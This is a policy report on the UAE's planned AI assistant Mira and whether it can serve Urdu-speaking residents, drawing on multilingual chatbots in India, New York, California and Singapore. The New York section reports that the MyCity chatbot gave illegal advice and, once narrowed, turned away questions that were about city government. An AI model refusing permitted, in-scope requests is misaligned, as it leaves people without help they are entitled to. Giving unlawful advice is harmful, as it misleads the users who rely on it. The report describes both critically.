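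The driver is code-switching when he puts an English verb into an Urdu sentence. People in the UAE have reason to do this with official terms, because they see "Emirates ID" and "renew" on English screens. A system that identifies the language by counting words could easily classify *Emirates ID renew karna hai* ("I need to renew my Emirates ID") as English and reply in English. A better design uses the whole conversation to identify the language and lets the user set the reply language with a button.

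Tabassum and colleagues note that their test does not cover Urdu–English code-switching, and they removed stray English text from the questions, so even Gemini's 90% is not direct evidence about messages of this kind. There is reason for some optimism, because large models have probably been trained on a lot of Roman Urdu from the internet. Mira's developers could check with little effort by writing each of a few hundred real requests in Urdu script, in Roman Urdu and in a mixture with English, and seeing whether Mira prepares the same application every time.

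### Finding an answer in Arabic or English rules

An assistant should not answer a question about a fee or a deadline from memory, because both can change after the model's training ends. Instead, the system usually searches official documents and gives the model the passages it needs. When the question is in Urdu and the documents are in Arabic or English, the system can either translate the question before searching or use a multilingual search model, which turns every passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists, whatever their language.

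Either kind of search can return the wrong page when a request uses everyday words. The driver's word *iqama* helps because it is close to the Arabic term for residency. If he said "visa" instead, as many people do, the search might return a page about tourist visas.

Official pages can also disagree, as they do on whether a newly arrived employee has 60 days or one month to complete residency. If the assistant's search found only one of these pages, it would give a fluent, confident answer in Urdu without mentioning the conflict. An English reader could open the other page and notice the difference, but someone who reads only Urdu would have to trust the assistant. Improving the model's Urdu would not fix this, so someone needs to be responsible for removing old pages from the collection and marking which authority each rule belongs to.

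UrduMMLU tests what models know without documents. Its scores suggest that a leading model can understand a question in Urdu, but they don't measure whether it can then find the right Arabic rule and explain the exceptions accurately in Urdu. Measuring that requires a separate test with questions whose answers officials have checked.

### Tool calls outside English

To call a tool, a model must do more than understand the request. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) explains that it has to learn to read the descriptions of the available tools, recognise when it needs one, write the call in the right structure and use the result. Most of the training examples for these skills are in English.

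*Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (Emanuilov, 2025) reported that even the most advanced multilingual models at the time struggled to decide when to use a tool and to write the call correctly outside English, and often mixed languages. Emanuilov trained three sizes of a Bulgarian model on 10,035 examples in Bulgarian and English, which improved the accuracy of their tool calls by up to 28.75%. The result shows that training can repair much of the weakness in a fairly small model, but not how often a current leading model would make a mistake in Urdu.

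UrduMMLU provides some indirect evidence, because it recorded how often each model failed to answer in the required form. With Urdu instructions, the failure rate was under 0.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.4% for GPT-5.4, but 11% for Qalb and 13% for Alif. Leading models can evidently follow a fixed format in Urdu, but choosing one of four answers is far easier than choosing among hundreds of government services and supplying the right permit number.

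*Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) takes the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used English test of tool calls, and translates its user requests, tool descriptions and system instructions into Arabic. Mira's developers could adapt this method to Urdu by translating only the requests and keeping the tools in English. If the English request produced the right call and its Urdu equivalent did not, the developers would know that language had caused the failure.

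### Names in three scripts

The driver's family may spell its name one way in Urdu, another in Arabic records and a third in passports. The name محمد can become Muhammad, Mohammed, Mohammad or Mohd in Latin letters. Converting a name from one script to another and back can change it further. Standard Arabic has no letters for *p* or *v*, so the Urdu name Pervaiz might become برويز in Arabic and return to Latin letters as "Barwiz".

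Computers store some Urdu and Arabic letters as separate characters even though they look almost the same. The name Malik, for example, ends in ک in Urdu and ك in Arabic, so a simple search for the Urdu spelling would miss the Arabic one. Tabassum and colleagues had to standardise these characters when they prepared their questions.

A system can avoid most of these problems by never spelling a name itself. It should use speech only to find a person's record, by identity or permit number, and copy the name from that record or the passport. When the driver says "my daughter", the safest response is to show him the relatives he sponsors and let him choose. If he has to dictate a name for a baby who isn't yet in the system, he should upload the passport and check the system's spelling against it letter by letter.

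### How errors add up

Suppose the assistant must complete five steps to act on a request: recognise the speech, work out the request, find the rule, fill in the fields and make the tool call. If each step succeeds 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole request succeeds about 86% of the time (0.97⁵). About one request in seven then fails, even though each step looks reliable when tested alone. At 99% per step, about 95% of requests succeed and one in twenty fails. These percentages are illustrations, not measurements of Mira.

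Real errors are seldom independent, because the assistant can have difficulty with the same user at several steps. Suppose the average of 97% comes from 90 users for whom each step works 99.5% of the time and ten for whom it works only 74.5%. If each user makes one request, about 90 of the 100 requests would succeed, which is better than in the simple calculation. But fewer than one in four requests from the ten users would succeed, which a single success rate for all Urdu speakers would hide.

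The Cabinet's strategy also includes a target to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, Gulf News reported. The target's meaning is unclear for a process that is already 86% accurate. If it means removing nine errors out of ten, failures would have to fall from 14% to 1.4%, and each of the five steps would have to work about 99.7% of the time. Catching mistakes before they do harm would probably be easier than making every step that reliable.

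### Checks that would help

Reading the details back to the user is the most useful check on misheard speech. If users noticed eight out of ten mistakes, they could correct about 11 of the 14 failures in every 100 requests, and three would go through. If the assistant said "I will renew your son Ahmed's permit for two years," the driver would immediately know that it had picked the wrong child.

An Urdu confirmation works only if it is generated from the fields that the system is about to submit. If the model summarises the conversation instead, the confirmation could mention a driver's daughter's permit while the application contains his son's number. For common services, it is safer to use a fixed sentence approved by a human translator, with gaps for the name, date and fee, than to have the model write a new one each time. The confirmation should use everyday words and be available as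 audio.

Too many confirmations would weaken the check, because people soon start saying yes without listening. An assistant can look up an expiry date without asking permission. It should get a clear answer before it spends money, cancels a permit or sends anything the user cannot easily take back.

If the assistant shows the official Arabic rule beside its Urdu explanation, with the name of the authority and the date, the driver can ask a friend, a typing centre clerk or an official to check the explanation against the rule. He may not be able to read the Arabic, but it is usually the legally binding version. He should also be able to keep a copy of what he agreed to in both languages.

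Other protections don't depend on the user. Ordinary software can reject a permit number that doesn't belong to one of the driver's relatives, a date in the past or a service he has no right to request. It can also limit the model to a short list of operations, so that a misunderstood renewal request cannot become a cancellation. Removing questions from forms also helps, because it leaves fewer answers for the system to misinterpret.

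The assistant should pass a request to a person when the user rejects its read-back of the request twice, when two official rules conflict, or when the records don't match what the user says. It should also send the original recording, the transcript and the draft application so that the user doesn't have to start again.

One of the federal AI agents announced in May might help the staff who take over. It gives customer service employees quick access to the information they need, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The employee also needs the authority to correct residency records, and either a language shared with the driver or a good interpreter.

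## What happened when other governments offered AI assistants in many languages?

India, New York City, California and Singapore have all offered digital help with public services in several languages. None appears to have published how many people used each language or how accurate the answers were in each. Most of the multilingual assistants only gave information, so they provide little evidence on whether Mira could complete a residency application in Urdu.

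### India's Kisan e-Mitra and Bhashini

The Indian government launched Kisan e-Mitra in September 2023. It answers farmers' questions about PM-KISAN, a scheme that pays landholding farmers 6,000 rupees a year in three instalments. Farmers can type or speak a question, or tap on a common one, such as a question about the status of a payment.

Wadhwani AI, the non-profit that built the assistant's AI features, explains how the assistant works in *Empowering millions of Indian farmers with instant AI chatbot support*. The software sorts each question into one of 49 categories, looks up the farmer's record and puts the details into a prewritten answer. Bhashini, the Indian government's language platform, provides the translation. Prewritten answers are easier to check, but a farmer whose problem falls outside the 49 categories may get no useful answer.

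In December 2023, members of parliament asked whether the assistant worked in all 22 of the country's languages. In the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Kisan e-Mitra* (2023), the minister listed five: English, Hindi, Odia, Tamil and Bengali. A year later, the ministry's *Beneficiaries under PM-KISAN* (2024) listed 11. These included Malayalam, Telugu, Kannada and Punjabi, which many people in the UAE speak, but not Urdu.

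Bhashini itself supports speech in 22 languages and text in 36, according to the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office. India's constitution recognises 22 languages, including Urdu, so Bhashini can probably process spoken Urdu. The farmers' assistant still lacks Urdu because someone has to add and maintain each language in each service.

Building the language technology also took years of collecting data. Bhashini's chief executive, Amitabh Nag, described the early work in Prokerala's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026). For languages with no digital data, the team brought pictures to villages and other places, and people described them aloud, then translated what they had said. State governments now run their own collection campaigns.

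#### How many farmers used it

By December 2024, Kisan e-Mitra had answered 8.9 million queries from 5.2 million farmers, according to the ministry. The number of farmers was equal to about 5% of the 95.9 million people who received the scheme's latest instalment at the time.

Use seems to have slowed since then. The table combines that figure with later ones from AgriTimes' *Govt deploys AI-powered Kisan e-Mitra and IoT systems to boost crop productivity*, the Press Information Bureau and the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare's *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives* (2026).

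| Date | Total queries so far | Stated daily queries |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 8.9 million | Not stated |
| April 2025 | 9.2 million | Over 20,000 |
| December 2025 | 9.3 million | Over 8,000 |
| February 2026 | 9.5 million | Over 8,000 |

The two columns are inconsistent. The total grew by about 600,000 in the 14 months to February 2026, or roughly 1,400 queries a day. At 8,000 a day, it would have grown by about 3.4 million. The ministry may count single messages in one column and whole conversations in the other, or it may have repeated an old daily figure.

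The number of users is also uncertain. In *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide*, the assistant's developer, Wadhwani AI, counts just over 290,000 farmers between the upgrade in February 2024 and July 2025. Either most of the 5.2 million farmers the ministry counts used the assistant in its first five months, or the two organisations count users differently.

None of these figures shows whether the answers helped. When members of parliament asked in February 2026 for measurable outcomes of the government's digital farming projects, the minister gave the number of languages and queries for Kisan e-Mitra. The figures for Bhashini also measure use. It runs its models more than 15 million times a day and serves over 500 government websites, according to News On AIR (2026), but these totals don't show how much of the use is in languages other than Hindi.

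#### A newer assistant that started again with two languages

In February 2026, the same ministry launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a broader assistant that farmers can call from an ordinary phone. The Free Press Journal's *Bharat VISTAAR Agriculture AI Tool Launched In India* reported that any farmer could get answers "in their own language", almost the same words UAE officials have used about Mira. But the service worked in Hindi and English, according to Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers*. On 13 November 2026, the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy reported that the state of Telangana was taking a major step towards offering it in Telugu. Bharat-VISTAAR had launched without Telugu even though the ministry's Kisan e-Mitra had worked in the language since 2024 at the latest.

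India also has multilingual services that rely on people. Kisan Sarathi connects farmers with agricultural experts, and 28.9 million of its 29.5 million users registered in person at a local farm centre, according to Prokerala's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). Only 21,517 registered through the mobile app. Registration overstates use, since the service has handled only 1.9 million queries in five years.

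Another system, Krishi Saathi, uses AI to help call centre advisers. It finds weather information, writes short summaries in 11 Indian languages, and has handled more than 279,000 queries, according to Wadhwani AI's *Automated news alerts powering smarter agri-decisions*. An adviser can notice a strange answer before the farmer hears it. MoHRE's call centre, which serves callers in 22 languages, could use AI in the same way.

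### New York's MyCity

New York's MyCity has a similar aim to Mira. The city announced it in 2022 as a single place to find and apply for public services. In autumn 2023, the city added a chatbot to answer business owners' questions, then extended it to city services in general in March 2025.

The evidence from New York City's MyCity is stronger on accuracy than on languages. People could apply for childcare help through MyCity in more than ten languages, but the main evaluation, the city Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), does not list the chatbot's languages. The Comptroller's *Report a Language Access Problem* states that local law requires the city to provide public documents in ten languages, including Urdu, Bengali and Arabic.

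The chatbot became known for giving illegal advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that when reporters tested it in 2024, it told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants with federal rent vouchers and that shops could refuse cash. Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that then-mayor Eric Adams admitted some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online.

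The city then added warnings and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. This may have led the chatbot to reject questions that were about city government. In the summer of 2025, when asked about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, it replied that it only knew about New York City government topics.

Few people used it by then. The city, which has more than eight million people, recorded a little over 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, or about 36 a day. Only 70 users rated an answer, and 50 of them (71%) rated it badly. Dissatisfied people are probably more likely to leave a rating, so the true share of bad answers may be well below that.

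The city's technology office claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate. The auditors found that the office had left some questions out of the calculation, and that counting every question would put accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. These lower figures also rely on the office's own reports, which recorded no inconsistent answers that month, although the auditors got different answers when they asked the same question twice.

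The auditors also found that small changes in wording affected the chatbot's answers. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but a detailed one when they moved "kid" to the end. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors concluded that people who speak English as a second language might be worse affected. They did not test this with such speakers, but the examples make it a reasonable inference.

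The chatbot never completed transactions. The business section of MyCity sent users to other agencies' websites to apply for licences and permits. The childcare section accepted applications through an ordinary online form and had received 140,760 by October 2025. About 46% of these came from families who did not qualify. The auditors suggested this was partly because the form did not check a child's age or the family's income first. The technology office replied that state law prevented it from deciding who was eligible, and the auditors answered that warning applicants would not count as deciding their eligibility.

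By 4 February 2026, the city had taken the chatbot down. The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable".

### California's 70 languages

Cal Fire, California's fire protection agency, launched a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE in May 2025. It gives information in 70 languages about wildfires and how to prepare for them, according to the Governor of California's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025).

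Cal Fire's chatbot had trouble with basic questions. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reported that it sometimes failed to identify who issues evacuation orders. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the project, reported in *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* that the chatbot's information about one fire was almost a week out of date. Translation would repeat errors like these in all the other languages.

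A Cal Fire official told reporters that a team of about four people tested the chatbot before launch with questions they expected from the public. So few people are very unlikely to have checked its answers in all 70 languages. Cal Fire was still correcting the chatbot in July 2025 by going through users' questions, and it does not seem to have published usage figures for any language.

### Singapore's four official languages and its migrant workers

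Singapore has gone further in letting people complete tasks in several languages, mostly through fixed text and ordinary forms. Singpass, its national digital identity and the nearest equivalent to UAE Pass, has offered English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil since 2022. The project required translating about 60,000 words into three languages, and government legal teams helped check the text against existing policies, according to OpenGov Asia. Residents can also book vaccinations and health screenings in all four languages, according to Smart Nation Singapore's *Multilingual Digital Services*.

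Translation often doesn't cover the messages that agencies send. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) explains in *Enhancements to the Singpass app (Factsheet)* that messages in the app arrive in whatever language the sending agency uses. It promised to work with agencies on translating selected messages. Singpass still describes the same limit on its help page. A Tamil speaker can therefore use the menus in Tamil but receive an agency's request in English.

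The four official languages also leave out many migrant workers, such as Bangladeshis. The Migrant Workers' Centre, which helps workers in distress, says it runs a WhatsApp chatbot in English, Bengali, Tamil, Mandarin and Burmese. OGP, a Singapore government technology team, has built a prototype called Fair, which explains labour rights and salary disputes in several languages, including Bengali. OGP says Fair can tell workers how to complain but does not file complaints for them.

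Ask TADM, a Singaporean chatbot for employment disputes, works out whether a worker has a valid claim and lets the worker file it, according to TADM's *What does our chatbot do?*. TADM mentions no language other than English in its description. Judging by the published descriptions, a Bangladeshi worker in Singapore can learn about a wage claim in Bengali but may need English to file it by chatbot. There seem to be no published results on how often workers used any of these services or won a claim with their help.

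### Whether quality differed between languages

The best evidence on quality comes from smaller projects outside government. *Multilingual Conversational AI for Financial Assistance* (2025) reports that an Indian finance assistant, before its developers adapted it, completed 20–45% fewer tasks in Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and mixed-language requests than in English. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), people mostly typed Nepali in Latin letters but got replies in Devanagari. The leading models of late 2026 would probably do better on both counts, but a government would have to measure each language separately to find out.

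### Which lessons carry over to the UAE

India's experience suggests treating the phrase "in their own languages" as a long-term aim until the UAE government publishes a list of supported languages for each service. The number of languages available in March 2027 will be more informative than the number promised. Support could also vary by service, with FedAI offering Urdu before ICP's residency service does, just as Bhashini supports languages that Kisan e-Mitra lacks.

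The problem with Singpass messages could easily recur with Mira. Suppose a Pakistani driver in Sharjah uses Mira in Urdu to apply to renew his daughter's residency permit, and ICP then texts him in Arabic about a missing document. He could miss the deadline even though Mira had handled his Urdu correctly. The Cabinet has ordered agencies to connect their services to Mira, but it would also have to make sure that agencies send messages in the language each user chose.

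New York's error rates don't apply to Mira, because the city launched its chatbot in 2023 and AI models have improved greatly since. It is still worth testing whether Mira shares that chatbot's difficulty with second-language English, since a large share of Mira's users will write English they learned at work. Better models also won't correct an outdated official page, as the Californian chatbot's old fire data shows.

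New York's technology office dropped a plan to let businesses schedule inspections because other agencies would have had to change their policies. The UAE Cabinet can order federal agencies to change theirs, so Mira has a better chance of completing transactions than New York's chatbot had. But a misunderstanding could also do more harm. A New York shopkeeper could check the chatbot's advice before following it, while Mira could turn a misheard request into an application that affects someone's right to stay in the country.

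Kisan Sarathi's tiny number of app registrations is a weak guide to the UAE, where most people live in cities and many already use UAE Pass. The share of Kisan e-Mitra users who needed a language other than Hindi or English would be more useful, but India hasn't published it.

Much of what is known about these systems came from outside the agencies that ran them. Indian members of parliament asked for the figures, and reporters and an elected comptroller tested New York's chatbot. Most of Mira's users will be foreigners, who cannot vote in the UAE and have no elected representative there to ask such questions. Mira's results by language would therefore probably become public only if the government chose to publish them. MoHRE could provide a baseline before March by publishing how many of its callers use Urdu, Hindi or Bengali and how often the call centre resolves their problems.

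## Which foreign residents might Mira still fail to serve?

Even if Mira handles Urdu very well, it could fail to serve residents who cannot read, cannot log in or do not control their own papers. Others might be able to use it but be afraid to, especially if their permits have lapsed. The UAE's data protection law exempts government bodies, and officials do not appear to have said who is responsible if Mira mistranslates something. No one seems to have published estimates of how many people each problem affects. Studies of migrant workers in the Gulf give some idea, but the best-known ones are more than ten years old.

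### Residents who cannot read well

In Pakistan's 2023 census, about 61% of people aged ten and over could read and write. The rate among Pakistanis in the UAE is probably higher, because most of them are men, who have a higher literacy rate than women in Pakistan. But if even one in five of the UAE's 1.8 million Pakistanis had trouble reading Urdu, which is a guess, a text-only service would fail to serve about 360,000 people. Census literacy is also a low standard, since someone who can read a short letter may still not understand a residency form.

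Speech would help most of these people, but someone who cannot read also cannot look back at a list of documents, so Mira would have to repeat the list on request or send it as a recording. Speech is also less private than typing, because many low-paid workers share rooms with colleagues. A worker who would type a question about unpaid wages may not want to ask it aloud in front of them.

### Phones and UAE Pass

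Sheikh Mohammed promised an assistant on everyone's phone. Most low-paid workers in the UAE probably have a smartphone, if only to call home, so an old phone, a shared one or a lack of money for data is more likely to keep them from using it. A service that people could call from any phone would avoid all three problems. India's Bharat-VISTAAR works that way, but nobody has announced a phone line for Mira.

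Logging in may be harder than getting a phone. If Mira uses UAE Pass, as seems likely, users will normally need an Emirates ID, a mobile number and a face scan through an app. A newly arrived worker has no Emirates ID, so he could be locked out during the weeks his employer takes to complete his residency, which is also when a wrong name or date of birth is easiest to correct. Officials have also promised Mira to visitors, most of whom have no Emirates ID, so the government will need another way to identify them. New arrivals could perhaps use that method too.

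### Employers and agents who hold the papers

A worker can also have a phone and an Emirates ID but little control over either. *A Portrait of Low-Income Migrants in Contemporary Qatar* (Gardner, Pessoa and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 90% of nearly 1,200 low-paid foreign workers surveyed said their employers held their passports. Qatar has since reformed its labour law, and UAE law forbids employers to keep workers' documents, so the percentage is weak evidence about the UAE in 2026. It does show that the practice was common in a neighbouring country with a similar sponsorship system.

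Evidence from the UAE itself is less representative. Human Rights Watch interviewed 99 female domestic workers there for *I Already Bought You* (2014), but it was looking for cases of abuse. Most of the women said their employers had taken their passports. Some said their employers had restricted their phone use or taken their phones, and a woman without her phone cannot use Mira in any language.

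An employer might gain control of a worker's UAE Pass account without taking anything from him. Many firms have an employee who handles government paperwork, and a worker who is unsure of apps might let that person set up the account, perhaps with a company phone number. Whoever controls the account could then sign for a lower wage or agree to a cancellation in the worker's name.

Mira would make such an account more powerful, because one login would open records from many agencies, including medical ones. The government could reduce the risk by requiring a new face scan before anyone signs a contract or agrees to a cancellation.

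### What direct access could be worth

These workers also have a lot to gain. If the government documents Mira is meant to supply include employment records, a worker whose supervisor keeps their contract could look up the wage the firm registered with MoHRE and the contract's end date.

A foreign worker can use the right to change employers to bargain for better pay, but only if he knows when his contract ends and what he is allowed to do next. In *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), Naidu, Nyarko and Wang studied a 2011 reform that let foreign workers in the UAE change employers at the end of a contract without the old employer's consent. Pay then rose for workers already in the country, even though many stayed with their employers, because those employers had to compete for them.

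Round-the-clock service would also help a domestic worker who has one day off a week and cannot easily visit an office, or a driver on a night shift who may be asleep while it is open. People who now pay a typing centre for simple personal paperwork could save the fee and avoid handing copies of their passports to a private office.

### People whose permits have lapsed

A resident can lose legal status because someone else fails to act, for instance if his employer closes without renewing his permit. He then has to find out how large his fine is, whether a new employer can sponsor him and how to leave the country if nobody will. Mira could answer these questions from government records, and few people would benefit more from clear answers in Urdu.

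Foreign residents whose residency permits have expired may be the least able to log in to Mira. An Emirates ID normally expires with the permit, and it is unclear whether Mira will accept an expired card. Mobile operators can also suspend a number registered to an expired card, which would cut off any login codes sent by text message.

The number of foreign residents with expired permits can be large. In the last four months of 2024, the UAE ran an amnesty that let them leave or legalise their stay without paying the accumulated fines. Dubai's residency authority counted more than 200,000 beneficiaries in that emirate alone. The number could be much lower today because the amnesty resolved many cases.

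### The fear of being known

Mira is supposed to identify users and draw on the records that agencies already hold. This means fewer forms for most residents, but someone with an expired permit may avoid Mira because it would link them to their records.

Some of that fear would be misplaced, because ICP already knows that the permit has expired, and the fine grows whether or not he logs in. But a login could also reveal his current phone number. If he wrote that he had been working in his cousin's shop since his visa ran out and wanted to put things right, he would be telling the government that he had worked illegally and that his cousin had employed him. If he asked a friend or a typing centre clerk instead, there would probably be no government record of the question. Pakistanis may be especially cautious after this year's deportations.

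A worker with a wage complaint may wonder whether his employer, who will also use Mira for permits and contracts, can see what he asked. Nothing in the published plans suggests that the employer could, but the worker has no way of knowing that unless Mira tells him before he types his question.

The National's editorial *The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026) also describes the government's aim as predicting people's needs and meeting them in advance. Most people would welcome a reminder that their permit expires next month. To send one, the system has to examine their records without a request from them, and the same search could produce a list of everyone who has overstayed. A published rule on which agencies may use Mira's conversations, and for what, would build more trust than a general assurance of security. So would letting people ask general questions without logging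 in.

### What the data protection law covers

The UAE's main privacy law is Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021. The UAE Government's *Data protection laws* describes it as an integrated framework for keeping information confidential and protecting people's privacy. The law gives people rights over their data, including the right to have mistakes corrected and to object to some automated decisions.

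These rights do not extend to government. The exclusions listed in Clyde & Co's *UAE issues landmark personal data protection law* (2021), a law firm's summary, include government data, government bodies that control or process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws*, another firm's guide, still described the government exemption when it was last reviewed in December 2024. MoHRE, ICP and the ministry behind Mira are all government bodies. It is less clear whether the private companies that may run parts of Mira are exempt, but the separate exclusion for "government data" could well cover their work too.

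A typing centre on the mainland is a private business, so the law applies in principle when a clerk there handles a customer's passport. Because of the exemption, the law does not apply when the customer gives the same passport details to Mira. Other laws still bind officials, such as those that make it a crime to disclose confidential information, but they do not give residents a general right to see or correct their files.

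Even for private companies, the law has had little force. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reported in June that the government had still not issued the regulations needed to apply it, and that the Data Office, announced in 2021, had never become fully operational. The data protection commissioners of two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, do issue decisions and penalties, but their powers cover the zones and not federal residency records.

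A new federal authority took over the Data Office's functions in June 2026. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it will manage government data sharing between federal bodies, oversee the design of digital services, set data standards and make sure federal bodies follow them. The AI minister, Omar Al Olama, chairs it, and it reports directly to the Cabinet. Morgan Lewis expects it to finish the missing regulations. That would help with private companies, but the authority is unlikely to act as a watchdog for Mira, because it has to promote the data sharing it would be policing.

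Officials have said more about security than about consent. On 25 November, the Cabinet approved a National Zero Trust Security Policy, according to the state news agency's text in Gulf News. "Zero trust" generally means that a system checks every request for access, including those from inside its own network. The Cabinet also described FedAI as having a single secure gateway. Such measures can keep out hackers and curious employees, but they do not limit what an agency may do with records it is authorised to see. Officials did not explain in the launch statements whether users can refuse to let Mira combine their records.

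### Who answers for a mistranslation?

Suppose a worker loses his job and asks Mira in Urdu how long he can stay. The Arabic text of the rule allows 30 days, but Mira's answer is 60. He leaves on day 60 and owes 1,500 dirhams, or 50 for each extra day. The fault could lie with the company that supplied the model, the ministry that runs Mira or the agency that published the rule. Unless there is some other arrangement, the worker will probably pay.

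If he asked for a waiver, he would need a copy of the conversation to show what Mira told him. A disclaimer like the one on MoHRE's automatic translations could weaken his case.

A Canadian tribunal took the opposite approach in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The reasoning suits Mira well, although the decision concerned a private company and has no force in the UAE. Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri, who heads the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government, told Al Bayan that Mira gradually moves the responsibility for knowing agencies and procedures from the individual to the government. If the government takes on that responsibility, it should also bear the cost when Mira gets a procedure wrong.

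Very little is public about the protections that would matter in such a case:

| Protection | What is public so far |
|---|---|
| Seeing the official Arabic text | The launch statements do not mention it |
| Reaching a member of staff | Commentators call for it; officials have not described how it would work |
| Correcting a record | MoHRE already allows corrections to job offers; no procedure for Mira |
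| Appealing against a mistake | No procedure for Mira |
| Keeping a copy of the conversation | The launch statements do not mention it |

The government has until March to fill these gaps, and some agencies may extend their existing complaint procedures to Mira. That would be a reasonable start, as long as people can complain about a misleading answer in the language they received it in.

### Reactions in November 2026

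Published reactions in the UAE were almost entirely favourable, which is weak evidence of what residents think. Al Bayan belongs to Dubai Media, a Dubai government company, and The National belongs to a media group owned by Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the agentic AI programme. Criticising the government in public is also legally risky, particularly for foreigners, who can lose their residency.

In a column praising Mira the day after the launch, an Al Bayan writer said it would work "in any language", which no minister is reported to have promised. Another Al Bayan columnist acknowledged that everything new has a negative side, but named no specific risk of Mira.

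The most useful cautions were mild. Al Bayan's article with Al Marri's remarks lists data privacy, accurate transactions, human oversight and a way to contact staff as conditions for Mira's success. Bin Bishr, who used to run Dubai's smart-city office, argued in The National that people should control their AI agents. That principle clearly applies to a worker whose employer set up his account, although the debate so far has been about users in general.

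An Al Bayan article presented as the views of citizens and residents quotes, among others, a government communications manager, a marketing director at the federal health service, two academics and a lawyer. They expect Mira to save time and spare people from re-entering the same data, and they are probably right. None of these five is likely to need help reading a form or to depend on a foreman for a passport.

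The academic El-Sayed Bakhit proposed judging Mira partly by the share of transactions it completes at the first attempt. That is a good measure, but it covers only people who make a request. To find the others, the government would also have to count failed logins and abandoned conversations, and ask workers who never tried Mira why they didn't.
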